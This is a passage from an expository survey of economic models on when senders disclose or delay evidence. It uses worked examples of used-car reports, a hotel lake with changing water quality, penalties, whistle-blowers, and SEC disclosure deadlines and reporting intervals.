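Buyers who see an engine report know at once what it is worth, and its date helps them guess whether the seller is hiding a gearbox report. Disclosing late would have no advantage if the seller could have only one report. By contrast, voters who hear of a scandal are unsure about the scandal itself, so they use the date to help them guess how well it would stand up to investigation. If they could check it immediately, releasing a fake would not help the sender on any date. Gratton and colleagues make this point about earlier models of disclosure, including that of Guttman and colleagues, in which receivers verify everything instantly and with certainty.

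The scandal model also depends on a deadline. The opposition cares only about what voters believe on election day, so each week of delay leaves one less week of scrutiny before then. A sender who cared about his reputation indefinitely could delay exposure but could not prevent it by waiting for a deadline to pass.

A late disclosure should therefore raise suspicion if its content is hard to check and a decision is close. If anybody can check it at once, the more useful question is what else the sender might have. Many real disclosures involve both problems. A company that announces promising trial results shortly before a share sale may be hoping that nobody has time to examine them, and may also have a second trial that it has not mentioned. The two effects then work in opposite directions, and their relative size would depend on how quickly investors can check the results and how likely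 the second trial is. (Laboratory evidence on how people judge early disclosure comes under "What company data and experiments show".)

Proof of when the evidence arrived would also affect the two cases differently. In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues describe, a party with a real scandal never delays, so voters who could see that a party had held its material for a month would know the scandal was fake. In the car example, buyers would learn nothing new from a date on the engine report, because they have already worked out that such a good report must have arrived on Tuesday. The arrival date of the gearbox report would be more useful to them, but a seller who is hiding that report will not show them its date either.

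## When facts change: old evidence, fresh evidence and timestamps

A used car can develop a fault after the mechanic inspects it, so a buyer trusts a year-old report less than one from this morning. In the sections so far, evidence was as informative on the last day as on the first, but it becomes less informative with age if the underlying fact can change. Good news then loses its value over time, so the sender wants to show it early or make it look new. He has a reason to wait before disclosing bad news, because it does less harm as it gets older.

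Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz studied a sender who must show evidence when he gets it or never. Kolb and Zhou let him show it at any later date, and compared evidence with and without a timestamp.

### Show it now or never

In Kremer and colleagues' model, a company's value follows a random walk, moving up or down each period by an unpredictable amount that averages zero. In each period, the manager learns the current value with a fixed probability and decides whether to disclose it. He cares about a weighted sum of the share prices in all periods.

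In the one-shot model, a manager never discloses anything worth less than the silence value. Kremer and colleagues proved that the disclosure threshold here is below the silence value in every period except the last, so some disclosures lower the share price on the day they are made.

Suppose a company is known to be worth 100. Its value then moves twice, each time by an amount evenly spread between −10 and +10, and after each move the manager learns the new value with probability 0.75. He cares equally about the two share prices. If only the first price mattered, his threshold and the silence value would both be 96.67, a third of the way up the range from 90 to 110. With two prices, the silence value is still about 96.67, but the threshold is 96.33. A manager exactly at the threshold faces this choice:

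| | First price | Second price, on average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose 96.33 | 96.33 | 96.33 | 192.66 |
| Stay silent | 96.67 | 95.99 | 192.66 |

If the sender stays silent, he gains 0.34 now but loses an average of 0.34 later. If he discloses now, investors know that the next value must be between 86.33 and 106.33, and they price the company at 93.00 if he is then silent. If he says nothing now, they know much less about where the next move starts from, and they price the company at 92.30 if he is silent again. That price is 0.70 lower, and he will have to accept the silence price about half the time.

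The second price is lower because investors mark down a silent company more when they are less certain of its value. With an informed probability of 0.75 and evenly spread values, the one-shot silence value is always a third of the way up the range. If investors can place a company's value to within 10 either way, silence lowers its price by 3.33. If they can place it only to within 20, silence lowers the price by 6.67, because a hidden value could be much worse. The manager in this model does not dislike risk, yet he accepts a lower price today to reduce investors' uncertainty.

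The proof starts with a manager whose company is worth exactly the silence value. Disclosing doesn't change today's price, so only later prices matter to him. Investors are right on average, so silent managers as a group can expect later prices equal to the silence value. But silence is most useful to managers with extreme values. A manager with a much better value can disclose the next value if it is still high, and a manager with a much worse value can go on hiding. The manager in the middle benefits less than average, so he expects later prices below the silence value. He strictly prefers to disclose, and so does a manager whose company is worth slightly less.

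The more the manager cares about later prices, the more he discloses early. If he cares only about the second price in the example, his first threshold falls to 95.62. Kremer and colleagues found that in the two-period model, disclosure in both periods is greatest when the manager cares only about the final price.

The result also holds if values drift upward, grow in proportion to their size or tend to return to an average. It fails if the manager can disclose only the latest change in value, not the value itself. Disclosing that change does not reduce the uncertainty left by his earlier silences, so he treats each period as a one-shot problem.

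### Why the ban on late disclosure matters

The manager at 96.33 discloses because he will not get another chance to show this value. If he could show it in the second period, he could stay silent now, take the price of 96.67, and show the old value later if investors had become too suspicious. He would then have no reason in the first period to disclose anything below the silence value. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that this is why their main result relies on the ban.

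They defend the ban on old evidence by pointing to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose material information promptly, so a manager who produced an old figure would prove that he had concealed it. Some evidence also expires on its own, such as an outside investor's offer to buy part of the company. According to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, published by the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), the ban brings out some negative news but reduces disclosure overall.

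A manager who must speak now or never may still ignore the future. In *Damages and Materiality* (2024), the company's value also changes over time, but the manager discloses whenever his estimate is at least as high as the silence value. This rule is best for a manager who compares only the prices he would get at that moment.

Reputation is another reason to disclose bad news. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski compared two policies for a manager with no second chance. A candid manager reports everything he observes, while a sparing one reports only what exceeds a threshold. When his rewards do not change over time, he never gains by mixing the two policies at any one moment. If news arrives rarely enough, he can stay candid until the next compulsory report. If he starts out candid and later becomes sparing, he switches sooner when news arrives more often.

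### A fact that switches back and forth

A hotel stands by a lake whose water is sometimes clean and sometimes foul. Guests pay more if they think the water is more likely to be clean today. On a random date, a laboratory tests the water and immediately sends the owner a report. He gets only one report, and he can show it to guests at once, later or never. Apart from this report, neither he nor the guests have any information about the water.

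The lake example uses Kolb and Zhou's model. The fact has two states, good and bad, and switches between them at constant rates. The sender's payoff at each moment is the receiver's estimate of the chance that the state is good now. When the sender has disclosed nothing, that estimate is the silence value.

Suppose that water switches from clean to foul, and from foul to clean, at a rate of 1 per month, so each spell lasts a month on average. The report arrives at a rate of 0.5 per month, or after two months on average. Guests start with an estimate of ½, which is also the long-run share of time that the water is clean. After seeing a report that is a months old, their estimate is ½·(1 + exp(−2a)) if the report was good and ½·(1 − exp(−2a)) if it was bad.

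| Age of the report | Chance that the water is clean now, after a good report | Chance that the water is clean now, after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A quarter of a month | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Half a month | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| One month | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Two months | 0.51 | 0.49 |

### Dated reports

Suppose first that every report has a timestamp that guests can verify. If the owner has a good report, he shows it at once. If he waited a week, guests would see that the report was a week old, and from then on they would have the same estimate of the water as if he had shown it on the first day. But they would have thought less of the water during the week he was silent.

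A bad report, by contrast, hurts the owner less as it ages. A new one would lower guests' estimate to zero, but they would give almost no weight to one from last month. He waits until showing the report would leave their estimate as high as the silence value, and then shows it. If he stayed silent any longer, guests would keep suspecting him of hiding something worse. Once they have seen the report, they know he has no other, and their estimate recovers toward one half.

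To calculate the delay, let a now be the age at which an owner discloses a bad report. The silent owners are those with no report and those with a bad report younger than a. As in the one-shot model, the first group's excess over the silence value must equal the second group's shortfall.

An owner without a report has an even chance of clean water, so he exceeds the silence value by ½·exp(−2a). An owner with a bad report of age u falls short by ½·[exp(−2u) − exp(−2a)]. For every owner without a report, there are ¼·exp(u/2) owners with bad reports of age u, per month of age. This number rises with u because more owners were still waiting for a report at earlier dates. The balance is therefore

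½·exp(−2a) = ∫ ¼·exp(u/2) · ½·[exp(−2u) − exp(−2a)] du, for u from 0 to a.

Working out the integral and collecting terms gives

3·exp(−2a) + 4·exp(−1.5a) = 1.

The solution is a = 1.16, so the owner shows a bad report after about 35 days. Kolb and Zhou's general condition sets the value of the oldest hidden report equal to the average of the silent group, and it reduces to the same equation in this case.

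We can check the answer by averaging over the silent owners. About 72 percent have no report, and their chance of clean water is 0.50. The other 28 percent are hiding a bad report, and their chance of clean water averages 0.325. The average for the whole group is 0.451, which matches the estimate from a 35-day-old bad report.

The silence value falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.46 after half a month and to 0.451 when owners disclose the first bad reports, then stays there. In the garage example, it kept falling for as long as the seller was silent, because a bad report stayed bad. Here guests know that any hidden report is less than 35 days old, because owners disclose bad reports when they reach that age. Disclosing a report at that age does not change the guests' estimate that day, but a month later the estimate has risen to 0.49, compared with 0.451 for an owner who is still silent.

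If reports arrived four times as fast, at 2 per month, guests would be more suspicious of silence. The silence value would settle at 0.36, and bad reports would come out after only 0.64 months.

The delay also depends on what guests believe at the start. If their starting estimate is 0.9, an owner who gets a bad report on the first day waits 1.43 months, because guests still think well of a silent hotel. If it is 0.1, he waits 0.59 months. In both cases, the delay for later reports approaches 1.16 months as the starting estimate loses its influence.

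Kolb and Zhou proved that this is the only equilibrium when reports have timestamps, and that it satisfies the minimum principle. At every date, the sender hides exactly those reports worth less than the silence value, as in the one-shot model.

The result holds only if a bad state can end. If foul water never recovers, an old bad report looks no better than a new one, so the owner never shows it. If the fact never changes, the owner discloses good evidence at once and never discloses bad evidence, and timestamps make no difference.

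### Undated good news can wait to look fresh

Now suppose the reports have no dates. Guests can see that the water was clean when the laboratory tested it, but not when the test took place. If they expect owners to show good reports immediately, they will assume any report is new. An owner can then keep a good report for a week and show it as if it had just arrived.

A short delay of length ε costs him (1 − p₀)·ε, where p₀ is the guests' estimate at the start, because they hold that estimate instead of 1 while he waits. In return, guests treat the report as younger than it is. If clean water turns foul at rate λ, their estimate after disclosure is higher by about λ·ε than it would have been. This advantage fades as the water changes, and the owner also discounts the future at rate r. If foul water recovers at rate ρ, the total gain is λ·ε/(ρ + λ + r). Delay pays if the gain exceeds the cost,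 which happens when

p₀ > (ρ + r) / (ρ + λ + r).

Kolb and Zhou proved that whenever this condition holds, every equilibrium has a period in which guests think the owner may be withholding a good report. The right-hand side is never lower than the long-run share of time that the water is clean, so for the condition to hold, guests must start out more optimistic than that and think well enough of a silent hotel that the owner loses little by waiting. With the rates from the previous example and a starting estimate of one half, the condition fails whatever the owner's discount rate.

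Owners cannot keep good reports back forever, because the silence value eventually drops below what even the oldest good report would earn. They also cannot release the whole stock at once, because guests would know they were seeing a mixture of old and new reports, and each report would raise their estimate to less than 1. An owner who waited a moment longer would do better, because guests would take his report to be new. Every owner would therefore prefer to wait, and the mass release would not happen. This argument assumes that guests would not suspect a report released after the others of having come from the old stock.

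### Stockpiling, release and openness

Kolb and Zhou constructed an equilibrium with up to three phases for the case where foul water never recovers. In the first phase, the owner withholds any good report. In the second, he releases it at a random moment, at a rate that depends on the calendar date but not on the report's age. In the third, he releases any good report at once. He never releases a bad report, because it would leave guests certain that the water was foul.

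The paper's example uses a starting estimate of 0.95. If we measure time in months, clean water turns foul at a rate of 0.5 a month, reports arrive at a rate of 2 a month, and the owner discounts the future at a rate of 0.5 a month, so income a month away is worth about 61 percent of the same income today. We can use the paper's equations to calculate what guests believe.

| Months since the start | Silence value | Guests' estimate just after a good report | Chance that a silent owner is hiding a good report | Silence value if reports had dates |
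|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.56 (release begins) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 57% | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 22% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 3% | 0.09 |
| 1.82 (openness begins) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.04 |

During the first half-month, guests learn almost nothing from silence, because they expect an owner with a good report to keep quiet. Their estimate falls only because the water may have turned foul. By the time the release begins, they think the owner is more likely than not to be hiding good news.

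In the second phase, the owner chooses his moment at random, so he must be equally willing to disclose now or a little later. As the silence value falls, he loses more by waiting, so guests must eventually react better to a later disclosure than to an earlier one. This requires a growing share of new reports in the stock, so owners have to release old ones faster and faster. The gap between the estimate after a good report and the silence value must grow at least at the owner's discount rate. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, the phase has to end.

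For much of the second phase, the silence value is below 0.5, the level at which an owner starting from scratch would show a good report at once. The owner here still waits, because guests who suspect his report is old would raise their estimate to only about 0.8 if he showed it.

With these rates, the first phase occurs only if the starting estimate is above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, random release starts right away, and at 0.5 or below, owners show every good report immediately. In general, the upper cutoff is (r + λ/2)/(r + λ) and the lower is r/(r + λ). The λ/2 appears because a report drawn at random from a new stock is on average half as old as the stock.

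Kolb and Zhou proved that only one equilibrium has these three phases, but equilibria of other kinds exist. In one, owners show good reports in the order they received them. Guests can then work out each report's age from the date of disclosure, but the owners still delay. If the starting estimate is above the upper limit, they also take longer to clear the stock.

The minimum principle fails here. At 0.56 months, guests value a silent hotel at 0.72, but they would value it at only 0.55 if hotels followed a different rule and showed every good report immediately. The hidden good reports raise the average of the silent group.

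It fails in the random-walk model for a different reason. The manager discloses some values below the silence value, which removes low values from the silent group and raises its average. Kremer and colleagues replaced the principle with their suspicious belief principle, which concerns the sum of the silence values over all periods before the first disclosure, each weighted by how much the manager cares about it. Whatever strategy he tries, the expected sum is no higher than it would be if investors knew he was using that strategy. Otherwise, he could gain by switching to it without telling them.

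### Undated bad news can come out in bursts

If foul water can recover, an owner with a bad report would like to prove that the report is old. He can't do so without a date, so guests average over all the ages it might have. If owners choose when to disclose without regard to the age of their reports, showing a bad one always lowers the guests' estimate at first. The owner benefits later, when guests no longer hold the absence of a good report against him. Patience now matters, because a more impatient owner hides the report longer. Kolb and Zhou showed that for any waiting period, a sufficiently impatient owner will hide a bad report at least that long, provided that owners disclose good reports at once.

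Owners would not keep showing every bad report as soon as they got it, either. Guests would then know that any bad report was new, and their estimate would fall to zero. They would also know that a silent owner had no report, so they would not think less of an owner for staying silent. An owner with a bad report would therefore do better to withhold it.

Bad reports can come out in bursts. In Kolb and Zhou's example, clean and foul spells again last a month on average, but reports now arrive at a rate of 10 per month and the owner is very impatient, with a discount rate of 5 per month. He shows good reports at once and saves bad ones for the next burst. Bursts come every 0.4 months, or 12 days.

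Just after a burst, guests believe that a silent owner has no report, and their estimate is 0.50. The estimate falls to about 0.20 after a week, because a good report would probably have appeared by then. It rises to 0.24 by the next burst as any hidden bad report gets older. An owner who discloses a bad report at that point lowers the estimate to 0.23.

If he had stayed silent at the burst, guests' estimate would have returned to 0.50, which would have been better for him for about three days. But within about a week it would have fallen to 0.20 again, while an owner who had disclosed would have been at 0.33 and rising. Overall, disclosure is slightly better for him. If the bursts were much closer together, he would skip one and wait for the next, because the bad reports would not have had time to age.

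If reports were dated and the rates were the same, the owner would disclose each bad report after about seven and a half days. With bursts, the average wait is about nine days, although a report that arrives just before a burst comes out almost immediately. The bursts can occur without any outside news, as long as the owner and his guests expect the same dates.

Bursts are an equilibrium if guests assume that a bad report shown between bursts is as old as any other hidden report would be. If guests instead assumed that every unexpected bad report was new, a sufficiently impatient owner might never show one.

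### Several undated reports about a fixed fact

Dates can matter even if the fact never changes, as they did for the seller who might be hiding a second report. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, studied people who pass evidence down a chain. For example, a senior worker tells a new one true stories about whether hard work pays, some from his own experience and others from his predecessor. He wants the newcomer to work hard, so he leaves out discouraging stories. Sometimes nothing gets through, and the newcomer cannot tell when the chain last broke or in what order the events happened.

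Suppose that if hard work pays, 50 percent of experiences are excellent, 30 percent good and 20 percent poor. If it does not, the shares are 20, 20 and 60 percent. A good experience is then 1.5 times as likely if hard work pays, so one would expect workers to pass it on. But every story also tells the newcomer that the chain is longer, with one more gap in which his predecessors may have dropped poor experiences. If workers pass on both excellent and good stories, and each handover succeeds with probability δ, one more good story multiplies the odds that hard work pays by

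1.5 × (1 − 0.6δ) / (1 − 0.2δ).

When half of all handovers succeed, this is 1.17 and the story encourages the newcomer, but when 90 percent succeed, it falls to 0.84 and the story discourages him. Above about 71 percent, where the effect reverses, workers who want to encourage their successors keep quiet about good experiences.

Antić and Pei proved that people conceal everything except the most favorable kind of evidence as handovers become almost certain to succeed, in equilibria that satisfy mild conditions on beliefs or disclosure rules. In Dye's model, by contrast, a sender who is more likely to have evidence discloses more of it. The results differ because a single disclosure in Dye's model proves that the sender is hiding nothing else.

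### What timestamps do for the receiver

As in the garage example, the owner's average income is the same in every equilibrium, so dates only affect which owners do well. In the three-phase equilibrium, undated reports help owners whose reports turn out to be bad, because guests think better of owners who stay silent, and hurt owners with good reports by the same amount on average.

Guests do lose when reports are undated. Kolb and Zhou measured their loss by the squared difference between their estimate and the true state of the water. Without dates, guests learn less from a report because they cannot tell how old it is, and they may see it later or not at all. In the three-phase equilibrium, they are worse off because good reports come late. If foul water recovers very slowly, there is an equilibrium in which good reports follow the same three phases and bad ones never appear, although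 bad reports would eventually come out if they were dated. For the bursts, Kolb and Zhou proved that guests are worse off if the owner is impatient enough.

A rule requiring dates can therefore speed up disclosure even if it sets no deadline. The theory supports this only for a sender with one important piece of evidence. Kolb and Zhou showed that a sender who may receive several pieces can still delay disclosing undated good news, but they only conjecture that such a sender would disclose dated good news immediately.

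### What a timestamp has to prove

The European Commission describes a qualified electronic timestamp as binding a date and time to electronic data. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), courts presume that the date and time are correct and that nobody has altered the data.

A stamp of this kind proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that it was new then, because anybody can have an old document stamped today. If the hotel owner has a bad report stamped when it arrives, he can later prove that it is old. But he can also make an old good report look fresh by waiting to have it stamped until the day he shows it. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to date the report when it tests the water.

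Kolb and Zhou give an example from sales in which a recorded date fails in the same way. A salesperson with a deal that is ready to close may put off closing it until the next reporting period. The contract has an accurate date, but that date does not show when the customer decided to buy. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a large software vendor were skilled at choosing when to close deals. They did it to earn higher commissions, and gave customers lower prices in the quarters that suited them, which cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. A manager who used those closing dates to judge when demand had risen would have been partly measuring the commission scheme. (The logs of AI agents raise a similar question, which comes under "AI agents that find a problem during a long task".)

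## What shortens delay: forced exposure, penalties and deadlines

Dated reports can bring good news out sooner, but the sender still decides when to show them. Receivers, or lawmakers acting for them, can limit that choice by exposing some of the evidence themselves, punishing senders who hide it, setting a deadline for showing it, or binding senders to a policy in advance. Each remedy changes a different assumption of the theory, and most also change what receivers can infer from silence.

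### Exposing some of the evidence

Suppose half the garages in a region begin sending their reports straight to buyers. Sellers who use those garages lose their discretion, the ability to withhold. Acharya and colleagues write q for the share of informed senders who keep it. For each uninformed sender there are then R = pq/(1 − p) informed senders who are free to hide. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the one-shot threshold becomes

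threshold = 1 / (1 + √(1 + R)).

When q is 1, this is the same threshold as before. The table shows what happens as q falls, if three in four sellers have a report.

| Share of informed sellers with discretion (q) | Threshold and silence value | Share of sellers with discretion who disclose | Share of all reports that reach buyers | Share of silent sellers who are hiding a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
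| 1 | 0.33 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 61% | 81% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 57% | 89% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 53% | 95% | 12% |

Forced exposure crowds out some voluntary disclosure because it makes silence less suspicious. If buyers receive half of the bad reports directly, a seller they have heard nothing about is more likely to have no report. They therefore offer him more, and a seller with a report worth 0.35, who would have shown it without forced exposure, can now do better by hiding it.

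The crowding out is fairly small. When q falls to 0.5, 81 percent of reports reach buyers, compared with 83 percent if sellers had kept to the old threshold. In this example, total disclosure always rises as q falls. But voluntary disclosures fall from 50 percent of all sellers to 23 percent, so a regulator who counted only those would think the policy had failed. Sellers who have no report benefit, since buyers now offer them about $7,870 instead of $7,330.

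When reports arrive at random dates, forced exposure lengthens the delay for sellers who escape it. If reports take 10 hours to arrive on average, then without forced exposure a seller whose car is worth 0.1 could disclose from hour 44. If buyers receive half of all reports directly, a seller who can still choose when to disclose holds the same report until hour 51. The average delay for such cars still drops from 34 hours to 20, because half of their owners cannot delay.

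A garage could also end its customers' discretion over disclosure by publishing a list of the cars it has inspected, without the results. Unraveling would then lead customers to disclose their reports.

### Penalties for hiding bad news

A penalty changes the assumption that the sender loses nothing by delaying. In the garage example, a constant penalty for each hour of hiding made the sender disclose bad reports earlier, but a court cannot impose an hourly penalty for a report it does not know about. It can punish the sender only after the evidence emerges some other way.

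Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, studied a company that faces this risk. The company is worth 1 at the start and may collapse to 0, at rate λ. Its manager sees a collapse immediately, but investors do not. Admitting a collapse is free, but proving that the company is sound costs c, perhaps because the proof would help competitors. Public news reveals a collapse at rate ν, and a manager who was hiding it then pays an expected penalty θ. The manager wants a high share price at every moment.

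If the collapse is permanent, a manager who admits it gets a price of zero from then on. If he hides it, he keeps the price of a silent company but risks νθ per unit of time, so he has no reason to admit the collapse until that price has fallen to νθ.

In equilibrium, once the price reaches that level, a manager whose company has collapsed discloses at a random moment, at the rate λ/(1 − νθ) − ν, which is just fast enough to stop the price of a silent company from falling further. If investors expected every such manager to disclose at once, they would take silence as proof that a company was sound and its price would jump to 1, so a manager with bad news would keep quiet. If they expected no disclosure, the price would keep falling and he would want to disclose.

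Suppose the collapse and its exposure each occur at a rate of 0.2 a year, and proving soundness is too expensive to be worthwhile. We can measure the penalty in years of the manager's earnings from a full share price.

| Penalty in years of full price | Lowest price of a silent company | Earliest confession | Average time from then until the truth about a hidden collapse comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
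| 2 | 0.4 | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| 5 or more | 1 | At once | None |

A company that collapses in its first year could stay silent for more than two years, even if the penalty is three times the manager's annual reward. Only a penalty of at least 1/ν makes hiding unprofitable from the start.

If a collapsed company can recover, the manager may keep waiting even after the expected penalty exceeds his current gain, hoping that he will never have to confess. Marinovic and Varas call this "gambling for resurrection".

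### Why penalties crowd out good news

Without a penalty, the price of a silent company falls until managers of sound companies pay c to prove that they are sound. Investors expect this, so the price of a company that still says nothing drops to zero. A penalty makes some collapsed companies admit that they have collapsed, so investors value the remaining silent companies more highly. The manager of a sound company then no longer pays for proof, because staying silent is free and keeps the price fairly good.

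The crowding out depends on the cost of proof. If the cost is low, managers disclose only good news despite the penalty. At intermediate costs, there is also an equilibrium where they disclose bad news. Managers are better off in that equilibrium, and Marinovic and Varas assume that managers coordinate on it.

A stricter law can therefore help companies as well as investors. Proof of soundness does not raise share prices on average, so for companies the money spent on it is wasted. Managers spend it only because they cannot commit to staying silent when the price is low. If the penalty is severe enough, they disclose bad news, which costs nothing. Investors can then infer from silence that a company is sound, so nobody pays for proof. Marinovic and Varas proved that a company whose collapse would be permanent is better off at the outset with a sufficiently severe penalty than with none.

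This argument is strongest where good news is expensive to disclose and bad news is unlikely to reverse. It also assumes that managers who disclose bad news pay no penalty and that courts never punish a sound company, though Marinovic and Varas acknowledge that frivolous lawsuits would add new costs. The result doesn't cover moderate penalties, under which companies still hide some bad news and pay when investigators find it.

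### Penalties that grow, and people who look

Damages in American securities cases tend to be larger the longer a company hid its news. Marinovic and Varas found that such a penalty produces a fixed delay instead of a random one. With the same rates as before, suppose each year of hiding adds two years of full price to the penalty, and a manager who confesses pays nothing. Every manager then confesses about 22 months after the collapse, unless somebody exposes him first. If each year adds four years of full price, he confesses after about 12 months.

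Punishing late confessions as well gives the manager a reason to confess today if the penalty is growing quickly, but a reason to wait if it is already large.

A fixed penalty also becomes more effective as the manager has less to protect. A drug company whose patent is about to expire earns less by hiding a side effect, so bad news clusters shortly before the patent ends. In one example, a company whose patent lasts one unit of time starts disclosing bad news at 0.23 and discloses all of it immediately from 0.45. With a patent lasting three units, these dates are 1.29 and 2.45. Longer patents may encourage invention, but in this model they also delay the release of safety information.

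We have so far assumed a constant exposure rate, but in practice the rate depends on who is looking. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion over claims that it had, among other things, withheld information on the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Marinovic and Varas trace the settlement to four employees who told the government about two internal studies.

An extension of the model adds a whistle-blower who chooses how hard to investigate. He pays k for each unit of effort and receives a reward b if he proves that the company hid bad news. Investigating is worthwhile once the chance that a silent company is hiding something reaches k/b. Some concealment must remain whatever the penalty, because if companies never hid anything, he would not investigate, and they could hide bad news safely.

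If the reward is fixed and the whistle-blower can investigate as hard as he likes, a heavier penalty does not bring hidden news out faster. Managers would confess more readily, so he would investigate less, and the two effects cancel. Whatever the penalty, once he has begun to investigate, a collapse stays hidden for an average of k/(bλ), where b is the reward and λ is the collapse rate. If k is 40 percent of the reward and the collapse rate is again 0.2 a year, this is two years, and doubling the reward cuts it to one. A heavier penalty does shorten the delay if the whistle-blower receives a share of it. The American program that Marinovic and Varas describe pays whistle-blowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected.

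### A clock that the sender starts

A deadline limits when the sender can disclose, but it needs a starting point. If the deadline is counted from when the evidence arrives, the receiver cannot tell when it has passed, because she cannot observe the arrival time.

The US markets regulator, the SEC (2023), faced this problem when it wrote a rule on cyberattacks against listed companies. A company must disclose a material incident within four business days under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that the four days run from the date the company itself determines that the incident is material, not from the date it discovered the attack.

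The rule thus involves three dates: discovery, determination and filing. It sets a fixed limit only on the time between the last two. The company must make its determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident"; the SEC had originally proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" (Debevoise, 2023). A company that takes three weeks to decide whether an attack matters and files four business days later has met the four-day deadline, but it has complied with the whole rule only if the three weeks were not an unreasonable delay.

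A company cannot postpone its filing just because an investigation is ongoing, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*. But the consequences of filing late are limited. Lynn (2023) notes that a company that files late does not lose its right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling securities, and that the rule partly shields companies from liability for securities fraud.

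Companies can also disclose an attack under Item 8.01, which covers other events and has no deadline. The guide *Cybersecurity Incidents* explains that some do so before they finish assessing the attack, because news of it is already public or rumored. In the theory's terms, they are responding to outside news or preempting it. Gerding (2024), in a statement published by the SEC, stressed that these companies must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the attack was material.

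The rule took effect on December 18, 2023, and 26 companies had reported an incident under Item 1.05 by February 2025, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). In many of the filings from early 2024, the company stated that the attack had not had a material impact. The count could be low because few attacks were material or because companies were slow to decide that they were, so it is of little use for measuring delay. The time from determination to filing would not be a good measure either, because a company that put off deciding whether an attack was material for a month would still look punctual. A study of delay would need the date of discovery, ideally from a timestamp that the company did not control.

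Companies were still using the item in the summer of 2026. River Financial Corp, for example, filed a report in June and later amended it three times. Five trade associations had asked the SEC in April 2026 to abolish the item, as Gharia (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. They argue in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that Item 8.01 and companies' periodic reports are adequate. If the SEC agreed, companies would no longer face a deadline with an uncertain start, and investors would rely more on voluntary disclosure and on reports with fixed dates.

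### Fixed dates

A calendar deadline doesn't depend on when the seller got his report, which nobody else knows. Suppose every car seller must show any report he has at hour 20. Before then, he behaves as he did without a deadline, because buyers will know the car's value from hour 20 onward whether or not he shows the report earlier. Just before the deadline, buyers offer a silent seller about $6,690. At the deadline, 63 percent of the silent sellers show reports, on cars worth about $5,340 on average. The other 37 percent have no report, and buyers offer them $9,000 again.

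Bad news clusters at a disclosure deadline even if no outside news arrives. The deadline also lets uninformed sellers credibly say that they know nothing. But if a seller can safely claim to have no report when he has one, buyers learn nothing from the claim, so a deadline still needs some form of exposure or penalty to deter false claims.

### When the sender chooses whether to learn

The models so far take the arrival of evidence as given, but a sender can delay it. A seller can put off the garage visit until after the deadline, and a company can be slow to find out how bad an attack was. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) lets the sender choose how hard to look for evidence.

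In their model, a company's quality is good or bad, and its manager learns which at a random time. He can pay to learn sooner. Investors cannot see whether he is paying or whether he has learned anything. Without a deadline, he discloses good news at once and never discloses bad news, so the share price falls while he is silent. Typically, an uninformed manager starts paying only once the price has fallen far enough, hoping for good news that would raise it. Investors expect this, so the price then falls faster.

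The sender pays to look for information only because investors will suspect him of having learned something whether he looks or not. If they could see how hard he was looking, and started with the same beliefs as he did, he would never pay, because learning would leave the average price unchanged.

If the manager must reveal everything he knows at regular intervals, he holds bad news until the next compulsory date and stops looking for news shortly before it, because he gains less from learning as the date approaches. Suppose he thinks quality is equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the company's price stays at 0.4 while he is silent. Disclosing good news would raise the price by 0.6 until the deadline. If he learned the quality with twelve months to go, his expected gain would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 12 = 3.6, equivalent to 3.6 months at the full price of 1. With one month to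 go, it would be 0.3. After the deadline he gains nothing on average, because he would have to reveal bad news as well as good.

Frequent reporting thus reduces both hiding and learning. If learning only corrects prices, frequent reports save money by reducing wasteful spending on it. But in Lee and Marinovic's model, the manager can also make a hidden investment in quality at the start. He invests more if he expects to be able to prove good results later, so less learning can mean less investment.

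They found that the best interval between reports is short when investment is either very cheap or very expensive. In both cases, investors are fairly sure of the company's quality from the start, so the manager has little reason to pay for information, and frequent reports encourage investment without discouraging much learning. At intermediate costs, investors are less sure and silence lowers the price quickly. A longer interval is better in this case because it preserves some of the learning that supports investment.

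In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let US companies report every six months instead of every three. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses Proposed Amendments for Semiannual Reporting*, argued that rigid rules had stopped companies and investors from choosing the frequency that suited them. Of more than 170,000 original comment letters received by August 8, 99.5 percent opposed the plan, according to a count reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

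Whether three months or six is the better reporting interval depends on the cost of investment, so Lee and Marinovic's results do not settle the question. In their model, the regulator also fixes the interval before anyone has learned anything, whereas under the SEC's proposal each company would choose its frequency once a year by ticking a box on its annual report (WilmerHale, *SEC Rulemaking Updates*, 2026). A manager who already expected bad news would have a reason to choose the longer interval, and investors might become suspicious of companies that switched to it.

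### Committing to a policy in advance

A car seller decides when to disclose a report after reading it, so he releases good news at once and delays bad news. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) studies a sender who commits to a disclosure policy before any evidence exists and wants the best outcome for its receivers. The best policy does the opposite, releasing bad news immediately and holding good news until a fixed date.

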